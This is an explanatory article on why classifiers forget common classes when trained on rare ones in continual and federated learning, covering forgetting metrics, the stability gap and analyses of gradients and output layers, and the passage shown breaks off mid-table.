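# The stability-plasticity trade-off in continual and federated learning: why models forget common classes when they adapt to rare ones

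## Common classes, rare classes and two ways to fail

The stability-plasticity trade-off is the tension between a learning system's need to retain what it has learned and its need to keep learning. In machine learning, it matters most in continual learning, where data arrive over time, and in federated learning, where data are spread across places such as phones or hospitals, which train a shared model without handing over their data. Rare classes make the trade-off harder to manage. A model that sorts animal photographs may have trained on thousands of pictures of dogs but only five of pangolins, and the extra training it needs to recognize pangolins can make it worse at recognizing dogs.

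### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of $K$ classes. Its feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns the image into a list of numbers, the features. The output layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logit. A function with the name softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If $f_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for input $x$, the probability of that class is

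$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a model can stop assigning an image to a class because that class's logit fell or because another class's logit rose.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and the usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$:

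$$\ell(x,y) = -\log p_y(x).$$

In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the correct class is the one given a probability of 67%, and 2.41 if it is the one given 9%. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, takes a small batch of examples and moves each weight of the network slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. Each example pushes the logit of its own class up and the logits of all other classes down, including classes with no examples in the batch.

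Because the network has two parts, low accuracy on a class can have different causes, which accuracy alone doesn't distinguish. The features may no longer separate dogs from wolves, in which case the network has lost knowledge. Or the features may separate them as well as before, but the output layer now scores wolves too high. In that case, only the decision boundary (the line in feature space where the model's answer switches from one class to the other) has moved, and correcting the output layer may be enough to restore the old accuracy. A class with five training images may never have had good features.

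### Head classes, tail classes and the imbalance factor

Real-world datasets tend to have many examples of a few classes and few examples of most. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2021), lists species classification, face recognition and medical diagnosis among the tasks with this imbalance. iNaturalist 2018, a standard dataset, covers 8,142 classes of living things, and its largest class has 500 times as many images as its smallest. Researchers call such a distribution long-tailed because, when sorted by size, the classes form a short head of large classes followed by a long tail of small ones. A head class therefore has many training examples and a tail class has few. The cutoff between them is a convention that varies from paper to paper.

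The usual measure of severity is the imbalance factor (IF), the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. An IF of 1 means perfect balance. To study imbalance under control, researchers take a balanced dataset and throw images away according to a fixed profile. The common choice, which Lin and Wang (2026), in *FedLTLib*, use for their benchmark of federated methods, is exponential decay. With the classes numbered from 0 (the largest) to $K-1$, class $k$ keeps

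$$N_k = N_0\,\rho^{k}, \qquad \rho = \mathrm{IF}^{-1/(K-1)}$$

images. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, so 500 per class. At an IF of 100 the decay factor $\rho$ is about 0.955: each class is some 4.5% smaller than the one before it, and the sizes run from 500 down to 5. The long-tailed version, CIFAR-100-LT, keeps just under 11,000 images in all. The ten largest classes hold about 38% of them. The ten smallest have roughly 60 images between them.

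The test set stays balanced. *A Theoretical Bridge Between Long-Tailed Recognition and Continual Learning* (Molahasani, Greenspan and Etemad, 2023) includes this in its definition of long-tailed recognition, which is training on classes of unequal size and testing on classes of equal size. Ignoring the ten smallest classes would cut a model's accuracy by ten percentage points on a balanced test, but by only about half a point on test data with the same imbalance as the training data.

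### Stability and plasticity

Stability is the ability to stay accurate on what one learned earlier, and plasticity is the ability to learn from new data. The pairing comes from the study of the brain. Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, asked, "How are stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos achieved?" In one of his examples, the link between seeing an object and reaching for it looks fixed in adults, but it adapts quickly when an experimenter puts inverting prisms in front of their eyes. Grossberg wanted to know what keeps a link that can change that fast from changing in response to every passing signal. His answer was adaptive resonance theory, a family of network models he had introduced in 1976, in which top-down feedback protects old memories while new ones form. In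 a later review, *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities*, he still preferred the term "stability-plasticity dilemma" to "catastrophic forgetting" because it covers the need for fast learning as well as lasting memory.

The name "catastrophic forgetting" goes back to experiments in 1989. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums of single digits that involve adding one, until it got all of them right, and then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five passes over the new ones. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network got every old sum wrong. By contrast, when volunteers in psychology experiments in the 1950s learned one list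 of word pairs and then a conflicting one, they forgot the first list gradually. In 1990, Roger Ratcliff found the same collapse in networks of other sizes and types. Both studies attributed it to the single set of shared weights that stores everything a network has learned. Shared weights give networks their main strength, the ability to generalize from one example to another, but they also mean that a change made for one example disturbs the rest.

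Researchers disagreed almost from the start about how much the networks had really lost. The early experiments counted a memory as lost if the network's output was too far from the right answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material. It often relearned very fast, so a good part of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. French adds that later work also found deeper forgetting. The dispute has never been fully settled, and it is the reason to distinguish lost knowledge from a moved boundary.

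Research on the opposite failure developed separately, in psychology. People process words they learned early in life faster and more accurately than words they learned late. Similarly, the items a neural network sees first in training can become entrenched, and the network never learns later ones quite as well. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, argued that forgetting and entrenchment are two ends of one continuum and criticized researchers for treating them as separate fields. They cited their own experiment, in which early items kept their advantage when one constant in the learning rule was set to zero, but lost it when the constant was 0.1, which makes the network more plastic. They acknowledged that an earlier study had found the advantage even with the more plastic setting, so the constant cannot fully explain the effect.

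Researchers still use both terms. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) apply them to language models and distinguish catastrophic forgetting from loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new data after long training. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) finds the same dilemma in AI agents that store notes in an external memory, even though their weights don't change. An agent that saves everything picks up new facts quickly, but the clutter crowds out older notes that are still valid. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), researchers have to assess stability and plasticity together. A network with frozen weights is perfectly stable but learns nothing, so a low forgetting score alone doesn't show that a method works well.

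Some researchers doubt that stability and plasticity must conflict. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses a mathematical analysis of deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network, to argue that many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Weights can therefore change a great deal without any loss of ability, and the network as a whole need not trade stability for plasticity. This seems right as a point about what is possible, and it is a good reason not to infer forgetting from the size of a weight change. But even if some weights work for both old and new classes, training may not find them, and whether it does depends a good deal on the order in which the examples appear and where they appear.

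### Joint, sequential and federated training

In joint training, all classes are present from the beginning, in mixed batches. Without resampling, each class appears in proportion to its size. In CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, a batch of 128 images contains on average about six from the largest class, while the smallest class contributes one image about every 17 batches.

In sequential training, the model learns one group of classes after another, such as the head classes first and the tail classes later. The hardest version is class-incremental learning, where new classes keep arriving and the model must distinguish all the classes it has been trained on so far, usually with little or no access to the old data.

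Federated training splits the data by place instead of time. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it for phones, whose photographs and typed messages are useful for training but too private to collect. Each device or institution that takes part is a client. A server holds the global model, the one that everybody shares, and improves it in rounds. One round of their algorithm, federated averaging, goes as follows:

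1. The server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients, a fraction $C$ of the total, and sends them the current global model, with weights $w_t$.
2. Each of these clients divides its own examples into batches of size $B$ and trains the model on them with ordinary gradient descent, going through its data $E$ times.
3. Each client $i$ sends back its new weights $w_{t+1}^{i}$. The examples stay where they are.
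4. The server averages the returned weights, giving each client influence in proportion to its number of examples $n_i$, and the result is the next global model:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^{i}.$$

If every client took part and made just one step on all its data at once, the average would equal one step of joint training on the pooled data. But clients usually make many steps between averages, because communication is slow compared with computing on the device. A client with 500 images, batches of 64 and five passes makes about 40 steps in a row on only its own classes. Each client's training within a round therefore resembles sequential training, and averaging brings the result closer to that of joint training.

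Averaging the weights of two networks does not always give a working network. McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of models for handwritten digits, with each model trained on 600 different examples. The average performed badly when the two models had started from different random weights. When they had started from the same weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone, which is why every round begins by sending out one common model. Both sets of 600 were random samples of the same data, so the comparison does not show how well averaging works when clients hold different classes.

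Such differences in which classes clients hold, and in how many examples of each, are called label skew. Early experiments created it crudely, by sorting the images by class and giving each client a couple of slices. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) instead draw each client's class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of proportions that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls the amount of skew. With a very large $\alpha$, every client has the same mix as the whole dataset, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client ends up with a single class.

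Work on long-tailed data usually reverses the procedure. For each class, Lin and Wang draw the share that goes to each client, which keeps the class sizes set by the imbalance factor (IF) but gives clients different amounts of data. IF then controls how rare a class is overall, and $\alpha$ independently controls how unevenly the clients share it. A tail class in the whole federation can still be the most common class on a particular client. In Lin and Wang's example, which uses CIFAR-100 with an IF of 50, 20 clients and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, most clients have no examples of the tail classes. This is only partly due to skew, because the smallest class has ten images and at least half the clients must therefore have none of them, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

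Values of $\alpha$ from different papers are not always comparable. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by each class's share of the data before drawing each client's class mix, whereas *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses the full $\alpha$ for every class. With ten equal classes, the 0.5 that the 2026 paper describes as severe skew is equivalent to 5 on the scale of Hsu and colleagues, where 0.5 means far more skew.

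Which classes a model handles poorly depends on how the training data reach it. Joint training on long-tailed data gives poor results on the rare classes by default, while training on the rare classes separately, either after the common ones or on devices that hold little else, harms performance on the common ones. Molahasani and colleagues describe two regions in weight space, one where the network does well on the common (head) classes and one where it does well on the rare (tail) classes. The regions overlap, and in the overlap the network does well on both. Joint training ends in the head region, and further training on the tail alone can move the weights through the overlap and out of the head region.

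## How head and tail accuracy are tracked across training

To follow common and rare classes through training, researchers test the model repeatedly and score each class separately. The scores form a table with one row per round and one column per class. The entry $a_c^{(t)}$ is the percentage of the test images of class $c$ that the model gets right after round $t$. In sequential training, the rows stand for stages of training instead of rounds. All the usual measures of accuracy and forgetting come from such a table, and each of them leaves something out. A small example has two classes and three rounds:

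| Round | Class A | Class B | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

The last column is the average over the $K$ classes,

$$\bar a^{(t)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} a_c^{(t)},$$

which on a balanced test set equals the share of all test images that the model gets right. Papers usually call it overall or top-1 accuracy. Here it stays at 60 while class A loses 30 points and regains them, and class B does the opposite.

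### Accuracy by class and by group

A heat map shows the whole table at once, with rounds along the horizontal axis, classes along the vertical axis and darker squares for higher accuracy. *Flashback* (Aljahdali, Abdelmoniem and colleagues, 2024) includes one for federated averaging on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It has many light squares immediately to the right of dark ones, where the model recognized a class in one round and largely missed it in the next. *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) charts the same dataset and in one version scales each round's scores to add up to 1. The scaling makes shifts between classes easier to see but hides any rise or fall that all classes share in proportion. The paper also measures the cosine similarity between successive rows of the table, which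 has the same weakness. It is 0.88 for rounds 1 and 2 of the example, but it would be 1 if every class had lost half its accuracy.

Both teams used data in which all classes are equally large overall, so their charts show the effect of differences between clients and say nothing about head and tail. With long-tailed data, it helps to sort the classes by number of training images. The more common solution is to average over groups of classes of similar size. For a group $G$ with $|G|$ classes,

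$$a_G^{(t)} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{c\in G} a_c^{(t)}.$$

The "many" group usually contains the classes with more than 100 training images, the "medium" group those with 21 to 100, and the "few" group those with 20 or fewer. In CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor (IF) of 100, these cut-offs give about 35, 35 and 30 classes. Accuracy can differ widely between the groups. In *Federated Learning on Heterogeneous and Long-Tailed Data via Classifier Re-Training* (2022), Shang, Lu and colleagues trained a model by federated averaging on ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 images each. The model's accuracy was 23.9% overall, 34.9% on the many group, 19.2% on the medium group and 7.1% on the few group.

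Even so, many papers on rare classes report little about accuracy on those classes. Lin and Wang surveyed how the original papers had evaluated nine federated methods for long-tailed data, and found that five relied mainly on overall accuracy, while the other four reported accuracy by group. That summary is somewhat unfair to the five. One, by Shang and colleagues, does give group scores for ImageNet-LT, though not for its main results on CIFAR. Two others started from data that are balanced overall and so have no tail to report.

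Fixed cut-offs also stop working when the dataset changes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so in its long-tailed version even the rarest class keeps 50 images at an imbalance factor of 100. Eight of the ten classes count as "many", two as "medium" and none as "few". Shang and colleagues moved the cut-offs to 1,500 and 200 images for CIFAR-10, which gives groups of three, four and three classes.

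Lin and Wang state the usual cut-offs for their whole benchmark but still report a tail score for CIFAR-10. They also report one for CIFAR-100 at an IF of 10, where the smallest class again has 50 images. Their scores for that setting fit a different rule, in which the 50 largest classes are the head, the next 30 the middle and the last 20 the tail. With this split, the group scores reproduce the overall accuracy of all 13 methods to within one point. A "tail" class would then have between 50 and 78 training images, far more than the handful a reader would expect. Tail accuracies from two papers are comparable only if both papers specify which classes they count.

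### Backward transfer, final forgetting and round forgetting

Group accuracy describes one moment. To measure loss, one has to compare moments, and continual learning offers a natural pair: the end of training on a task, meaning one group of classes, and the end of all training. If $a_i^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $j$, and there are $n$ tasks, backward transfer is

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left(a_i^{(n)} - a_i^{(i)}\right).$$

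A negative value means that later training reduced accuracy on earlier tasks on average, and a positive value means that it improved accuracy. Some papers reverse the sign and call the result average forgetting.

Federated training has no moment at which the model has finished learning a class, because clients that hold the class may take part in any round. Lee and colleagues therefore compare the last round, $T$, with the best earlier one:

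$$F = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ \max_{t<T}\left(a_c^{(t)} - a_c^{(T)}\right).$$

Final forgetting is the average drop from each class's earlier peak accuracy to its final accuracy. In the example, class A ends at its earlier peak of 80 and class B ends 30 points below its peak of 70, so final forgetting is 15 points, even though both classes finish with the same accuracy they had after round 1.

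Aljahdali and colleagues object that a single number for the whole run is too coarse, and that a gain in one class can mask a loss in another. Their round forgetting counts only the drops from one round to the next:

$$F_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\ a_c^{(t-1)} - a_c^{(t)}\right).$$

In round 2 of the example, class A loses 30 points and class B loses none, so round forgetting, the average loss across the two classes, is 15 points. In round 3 the classes swap roles, and round forgetting is again 15 points. The average gain is also 15 points in each round. The change in mean accuracy always equals the average gain minus round forgetting, so readers can calculate the average gain when a paper reports mean accuracy and round forgetting.

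Final forgetting tends to overstate loss because it is measured from the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose a class's accuracy fluctuates around a constant level, independently from round to round, with a standard deviation of five points. Over 200 rounds, its peak will average about 14 points above that level, so final forgetting will average about 14 points even though the model has lost nothing. Over 20 rounds, the figure would be about 9. This makes it hard to compare runs that differ in length or in amount of noise.

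Lee and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with federated averaging, giving each client two slices of data sorted by class. The network ended at 40% accuracy with a final forgetting of 59 points. Final forgetting is the average peak accuracy minus the average final accuracy, so the average class must have peaked at about 99%. A network that small is unlikely ever to have been able to tell all ten classes apart that well. A model that labels every picture "dog" gets all the dogs right, and a round dominated by clients with many dogs can push a model in that direction. Such a peak reflects a temporary bias toward one class, so accuracy on dogs can fall from it without the model losing any ability to recognize them.

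For all seven methods tested in this setting, accuracy and final forgetting add up to between 96% and 99%. Final forgetting was therefore close to 100% minus the accuracy, so the close relation observed between less forgetting and better performance is partly arithmetic. Precision, the share of the model's "dog" answers that are correct, would help identify accuracy peaks that occur because the model answers "dog" too often, since precision is low in that case.

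Round forgetting does not require finding a peak, but it is still affected by noise. Under the same assumption of five-point fluctuations, it would average almost three points in every round, for as long as training continues. It also understates slow decline. A model that loses half a point on every class in each of 100 rounds has a round forgetting of only 0.5, although it ends 50 points lower. Using the two measures together helps to distinguish oscillation from decline. When round forgetting is high but the accuracies averaged over several rounds stay level, the model is repeatedly losing and regaining accuracy on different classes.

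Neither measure shows whether the model never learned a class. A tail class with zero accuracy in every round has zero forgetting, so a method can lower its average forgetting by ignoring the tail. Conversely, a method that raises accuracy on a tail class from 0 to 30% and then lets it fall to 20% adds to its forgetting score, even though it did better on that class than a method that never learned it.

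Many papers report only the best round, as Lin and Wang do for overall accuracy. This hides any later decline and favors unstable methods, since the best of many fluctuating scores is higher than the typical one. It also tends to overestimate accuracy if the round is chosen using test accuracy. Choosing the best round separately for each class or group is worse. In the example, it would give 80 for class A and 70 for class B, a mean of 75 that no single model reached.

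### Testing between updates and the stability gap

A table with one row per task or round does not show how accuracy changes between rows. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) proposed testing the model every few updates, and most of its experiments tested after every update. To reduce computation, they used a sample of 1,000 test images per task.

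They began with experience replay, a method that stores some examples of earlier classes and mixes them into later batches. Judged at the end of each task, it looked reasonably stable. The finer curves showed that accuracy on old tasks collapsed within the first updates on a new one and then partly recovered. They named this temporary drop the stability gap. To measure it, they averaged the lowest accuracy that each earlier task reached at any time after the model had learned it. If the model is now learning task $k$,

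$$\text{min-ACC} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ \min_{n}\ a_i^{(n)},$$

where $n$ runs over all tests since the end of training on task $i$. A companion measure adds the accuracy on the current task, $a_k$, so that a model cannot score well by refusing to learn:

$$\text{WC-ACC} = \frac{1}{k}\,a_k + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\text{min-ACC}.$$

On Split-MiniImagenet, which presents 100 classes in 20 tasks of five, the final average accuracy was 32.9%, but min-ACC was only 0.5%. The model had therefore failed almost completely on nearly every earlier task at some point during training. Windowed forgetting, which records the largest drop in accuracy within a fixed number of consecutive tests, averaged 57 points per task over ten tests. When the model was tested only every 1,000 updates, min-ACC rose to 3.6%. Part of that difference arises because additional tests can only lower a minimum or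 leave it unchanged, but the accuracy curves also show the dips directly.

The drop was larger when successive tasks differed more. In a controlled experiment, the model learned handwritten digits in three successive orientations. When the rotation between tasks increased from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points, while min-ACC fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting each update into a part that improves the new task and a part that protects the old tasks. At the switch, the model has just finished training on the old data, so its loss on them is near a minimum and the protective part is close to zero. The first updates therefore depend almost entirely on the new data. The protective part becomes strong enough to raise accuracy again only after the weights have moved and the old loss has risen. On this account, replay preserves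 old classes at least partly by relearning them. The same reasoning applies to methods that penalize changes in the model's outputs or weights, because there is no change to penalize before the first update, and the gap appeared in experiments with these methods too.

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found that accuracy on the old task dips even when training continues on all the old and new data together. Accuracy can also drop when the new data has the same distribution as the old. *Chunking* (2023) divided datasets into portions with the same distribution, trained on one portion after another, and found sudden drops at the switches in all but one of its plots.

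These results suggest that the stability gap comes from how training moves the weights. Even when a path of steadily low loss connects the old weights to weights that work well for all the data, training tends to leave that path at the switch. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025) review this work in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* and attribute part of the problem to momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that carries part of each step into the next and can make the weights overshoot. Their optimizer, which briefly amplifies the network's responses when its predictions are uncertain, reduced the gap but did not remove it.

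*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) switches between tasks gradually. The weight of the new objective rises from 0 to 1 while that of the old one falls, so that the first updates do not overwrite what both tasks can share. On sequences of 100 tasks made by shuffling the pixels or labels of CIFAR-10, this gave better accuracy on the new tasks than an abrupt switch. Stretching the transition over each entire task made results much worse, because the old data then held back learning on the new task.

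For the distinction between lost knowledge and a moved boundary, the most useful experiment comes from Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*. They kept the network's features and replaced only the output layer at test time. Their substitute, a nearest-mean classifier, averages the features of each class's training images and assigns a test image to the class with the closest average. They measured the gap as the largest relative drop on an old task $i$ during training on a new one:

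$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \frac{a_i^{\text{before}} - \min_n a_i^{(n)}}{a_i^{\text{before}}}.$$

On CIFAR-100 in five tasks, the drop was 54% with the ordinary output layer and 14% with the nearest-mean classifier. Across four such comparisons, the drop was two to four times as large with the ordinary layer. Most of the temporary drop therefore came from shifts in the output layer's decision boundaries, while the features still separated the old classes fairly well. The 14% is a best case because the class averages used all the old training images. With a memory of 2,000 stored images, the drop was 24%. The team also tested only once per pass through the data, so they may have missed shorter dips.

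The gap occurs in language models as well as image classifiers. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports that when language models continue training on medical text, their performance on medical tasks first falls and then rises.

The timing of a test matters especially for rare classes, because training on them can be short. All the images of the ten smallest classes of CIFAR-100-LT at an IF of 100 fit into one batch of 64, so ten passes over them make only ten updates. A test straight afterwards may measure accuracy on the common classes at its lowest point. In federated training, a table with one row per round shows accuracy only after averaging, so it doesn't show whether a client's model forgot a class and relearned it in between.

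### What a paper should report

A paper that claims to help rare classes without harming common ones should report the accuracy of every class in every round, at least as a heat map, with the classes sorted by size and labelled with their training counts. If it also reports accuracy by group, it should state the cut-offs and the number of classes in each group, and choose cut-offs that leave no group empty. The main result should be the accuracy at a round fixed in advance, or the average over the last several rounds, with the spread across repeated runs. The paper can also report the accuracy at the best round if the authors chose that round using separate validation data.

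Forgetting scores are most informative when reported separately for head and tail classes, alongside the accuracies before the drop and the gains made in the same rounds. Comparison with joint training on the same data helps show whether low accuracy on a tail class reflects forgetting or the difficulty of learning the class from so few images. If accuracy on a class falls, testing the same features with a nearest-mean classifier can show whether only the decision boundary moved. A paper should also include tests from within a training stage if the model is in use while it trains or if the stage lasts only a few updates.

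## How training on rare classes overwrites common ones

When a network that has learned the common classes then trains only on the rare ones, every update changes both the output layer and the feature extractor. Accuracy on the common classes can therefore fall because the decision boundaries moved, because the features deteriorated, or both.

### Why the logits of absent classes fall

The cross-entropy loss of one example equals $-f_y(x) + \log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class $c$ is the predicted probability minus the label:

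$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_c} = p_c(x) - \mathbf{1}[c=y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so an example raises the logit of its own class and lowers each of the others in proportion to the probability the network gave it. In joint training these pushes roughly balance, because dog pictures raise the dog logit and all other pictures lower it. Once the dog pictures stop, only the downward pushes remain, as Guo, Liu and Zhao (2023), in *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning*, point out.

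Take a network with two head classes and one tail class, and a tail image to which it gives logits of 2, 1 and 0. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the logits, two steps on this image go as follows:

| | Head class 1 | Head class 2 | Tail class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Change in step 1 | −0.665 | −0.245 | +0.910 |
| Logits after step 1 | 1.335 | 0.755 | 0.910 |
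| Probabilities | 0.452 | 0.253 | 0.295 |
| Change in step 2 | −0.452 | −0.253 | +0.705 |
| Logits after step 2 | 0.883 | 0.502 | 1.615 |

The network now classifies the tail image correctly. The effect on head images depends on which weights changed. The output layer computes $f_c(x) = w_c\cdot\phi(x) + b_c$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features, $w_c$ holds the weights of class $c$, and the bias $b_c$ is the same for every image. If the two steps changed only the biases, the lead of the first head class over the tail class shrank by 2.73 on every image, so the network misclassifies any image of that class whose lead was smaller than 2.73. This includes images for which it had assigned the correct class 15 times the probability of the tail class. For the second head class, the threshold is 2.11. In this case the features are unchanged, so restoring the three biases would undo all of the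 damage.

Typical step sizes are 0.1 or less, but training on the tail also takes many more than two steps. It changes the weights $w_c$ as well as the biases. After one step of size $\eta$ on a tail image $x'$ with label $y'$, the logit of class $c$ for some other image $x$ changes by

$$\Delta f_c(x) = -\eta\,\bigl(p_c(x') - \mathbf{1}[c=y']\bigr)\bigl(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x') + 1\bigr).$$

The 1 at the end comes from the bias. The dot product before it measures how strongly the two images activate the same features. In many image networks features cannot be negative, so the dot product cannot be negative, and training on a tail image lowers every head logit on every image.

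Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, derived the same relation without the bias term and used it to explain which old classes lose the most accuracy. In one experiment, networks learned to recognize deer, dogs, ships and trucks, and then trained on cats and horses. They generally lost more accuracy on deer and dogs than on ships and trucks, although in one type of network accuracy on trucks fell about as much as on the animals. Forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity, where the new images share features with the old ones but carry different labels. Overlap alone doesn't cause forgetting, since a second stage with the same images and labels as the first would only continue the old training.

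As a result, the model tends to choose the classes it learned last, which the survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) calls task-recency bias. The bias persists even when some old examples remain in training. Guo and colleagues trained on batches of ten new images and ten stored ones, and added up the upward and downward pushes on each class. For old classes the downward pushes were larger, and the imbalance tended to grow as more classes arrived, leaving fewer images of each old class per batch. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) found a corresponding imbalance in the weights, which were much larger on average for new classes than for old ones.

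Changing the loss tests this more directly. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes one option, computing the softmax only over the classes present in the batch so that absent classes receive no push. *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2022) used a nearly equivalent loss and found that it made several protective methods competitive without storing old data. Other researchers had dismissed these methods as failures in this setting. The downward pushes must therefore have caused a good part of their failure.

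Removing the pushes does not teach the network where the boundary between old and new classes should be. If no batch ever contained both dogs and pangolins, training never compared the two. Guo and colleagues argue that such a network would classify poorly even if it had forgotten nothing. Its low accuracy would then come from never having learned the boundary, rather than from the boundary moving.

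### When a tail update damages the features

The gradient of the tail loss also passes through the output layer into every layer below. Write $\theta$ for all the weights of the network, $L_H$ for its average loss on head examples, and $g_H$ and $g_T$ for the gradients of the head loss and the tail loss. A tail step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_T$. To first order, the head loss changes by

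$$L_H(\theta - \eta g_T) - L_H(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_H\cdot g_T.$$

A training step on the rare (tail) classes also lowers the loss on the common (head) classes if the gradients of the two losses have a positive dot product, meaning the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. If the angle exceeds 90 degrees, the dot product is negative and the step raises the head loss. Some protective methods check for this conflict and rotate the update when it occurs.

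The dot product of the two gradients is a sum over weights, and a weight contributes only if both gradients would change it. If head and tail classes used separate weights, they would not interfere, but the tail classes could not benefit from features learned on thousands of head images. When the classes share features, almost every weight contributes, and each contribution can be positive or negative.

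For the output layer the sum has a simple form. With $r_c(x) = p_c(x) - \mathbf{1}[c=y]$ for a head image $x$ and the same quantity for a tail image $x'$, it is

$$\bigl(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')+1\bigr)\sum_c r_c(x)\,r_c(x').$$

If the head image belongs to the first head class and also has logits of 2, 1 and 0, the sum over classes is about −0.24, so the two images pull the output layer in opposing directions. The sum can be positive when the network wrongly assigns both images to a class that neither belongs to, because training on either image then lowers that class's logit. The two updates are more likely to align in the lower layers, since a better detector of edges or fur can help with both dogs and pangolins.

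Closer to the output, training affects the features in a similar way to the logits. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) analyzes a simplified model with squared loss and one output layer for all classes. Images of new classes have a target of zero for every old class, which adds a suppressive term to the update. This term pushes features away from the old classes' output weights. If pangolin pictures activate a feature that the network also uses to recognize dogs, training on them weakens that feature's contribution to the dog logit.

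The first-order formula is least informative at the moment of the switch, when the head loss is near a minimum and $g_H$ is close to zero, as in the account of the stability gap. The next term in the expansion then matters more:

$$L_H(\theta - \eta g_T) - L_H(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_H\cdot g_T + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_T^{\top} H\, g_T.$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the head loss, which describes its curvature. At a minimum the curvature term cannot be negative, so to this order a step in any direction leaves the head loss unchanged or raises it. If the step raises the loss, the weights are no longer at the minimum and $g_H$ is no longer zero. Another tail step in the same direction then raises the head loss further. The head and tail gradients can therefore conflict during tail training even if they did not at the start.

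Molahasani and colleagues measured the curvature for a network trained on the head classes of CIFAR-100-LT. The largest eigenvalue of $H$ was about 0.2, so moving the weights a distance $d$ from the minimum adds at most about $0.1\,d^2$ to the head loss. This estimate holds only near the minimum, and unprotected training can move the weights far beyond that region. In a separate check with a different network, the average head loss was 0.017 after the first stage. Their figures imply that it rose above 24 at the worst point of tail training without protection. At a loss of 24 on an image, the network gives the correct class a probability of less than one in ten billion. A network can reach such a loss even with its features intact if its head logits are low enough.

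### Retraining the output layer

Researchers find out how much the features have lost by freezing them, training a new output layer, called a linear probe, on the old classes, and measuring its accuracy. Like the nearest-mean classifier that Łapacz and colleagues used, a linear probe shows how well the features still separate the old classes, but it learns its boundaries instead of deriving them from class averages.

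Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, applied probes to CIFAR-10 in two groups of five classes and to CIFAR-100 in ten groups of ten. Ramasesh and colleagues also split CIFAR-10 in two, but gave their probe access to every layer of the network. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, repeated the ten-group experiment on CIFAR-100. None of the runs below used any protection against forgetting, and all figures are accuracies in percent on the first group of classes:

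| Experiment | Network, before → after later training | Probe, before → after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Davari and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 85 → 63.6 | 85.8 → 80.1 |
| Davari and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 82.2 → 20.8 | not given → 64.8 |
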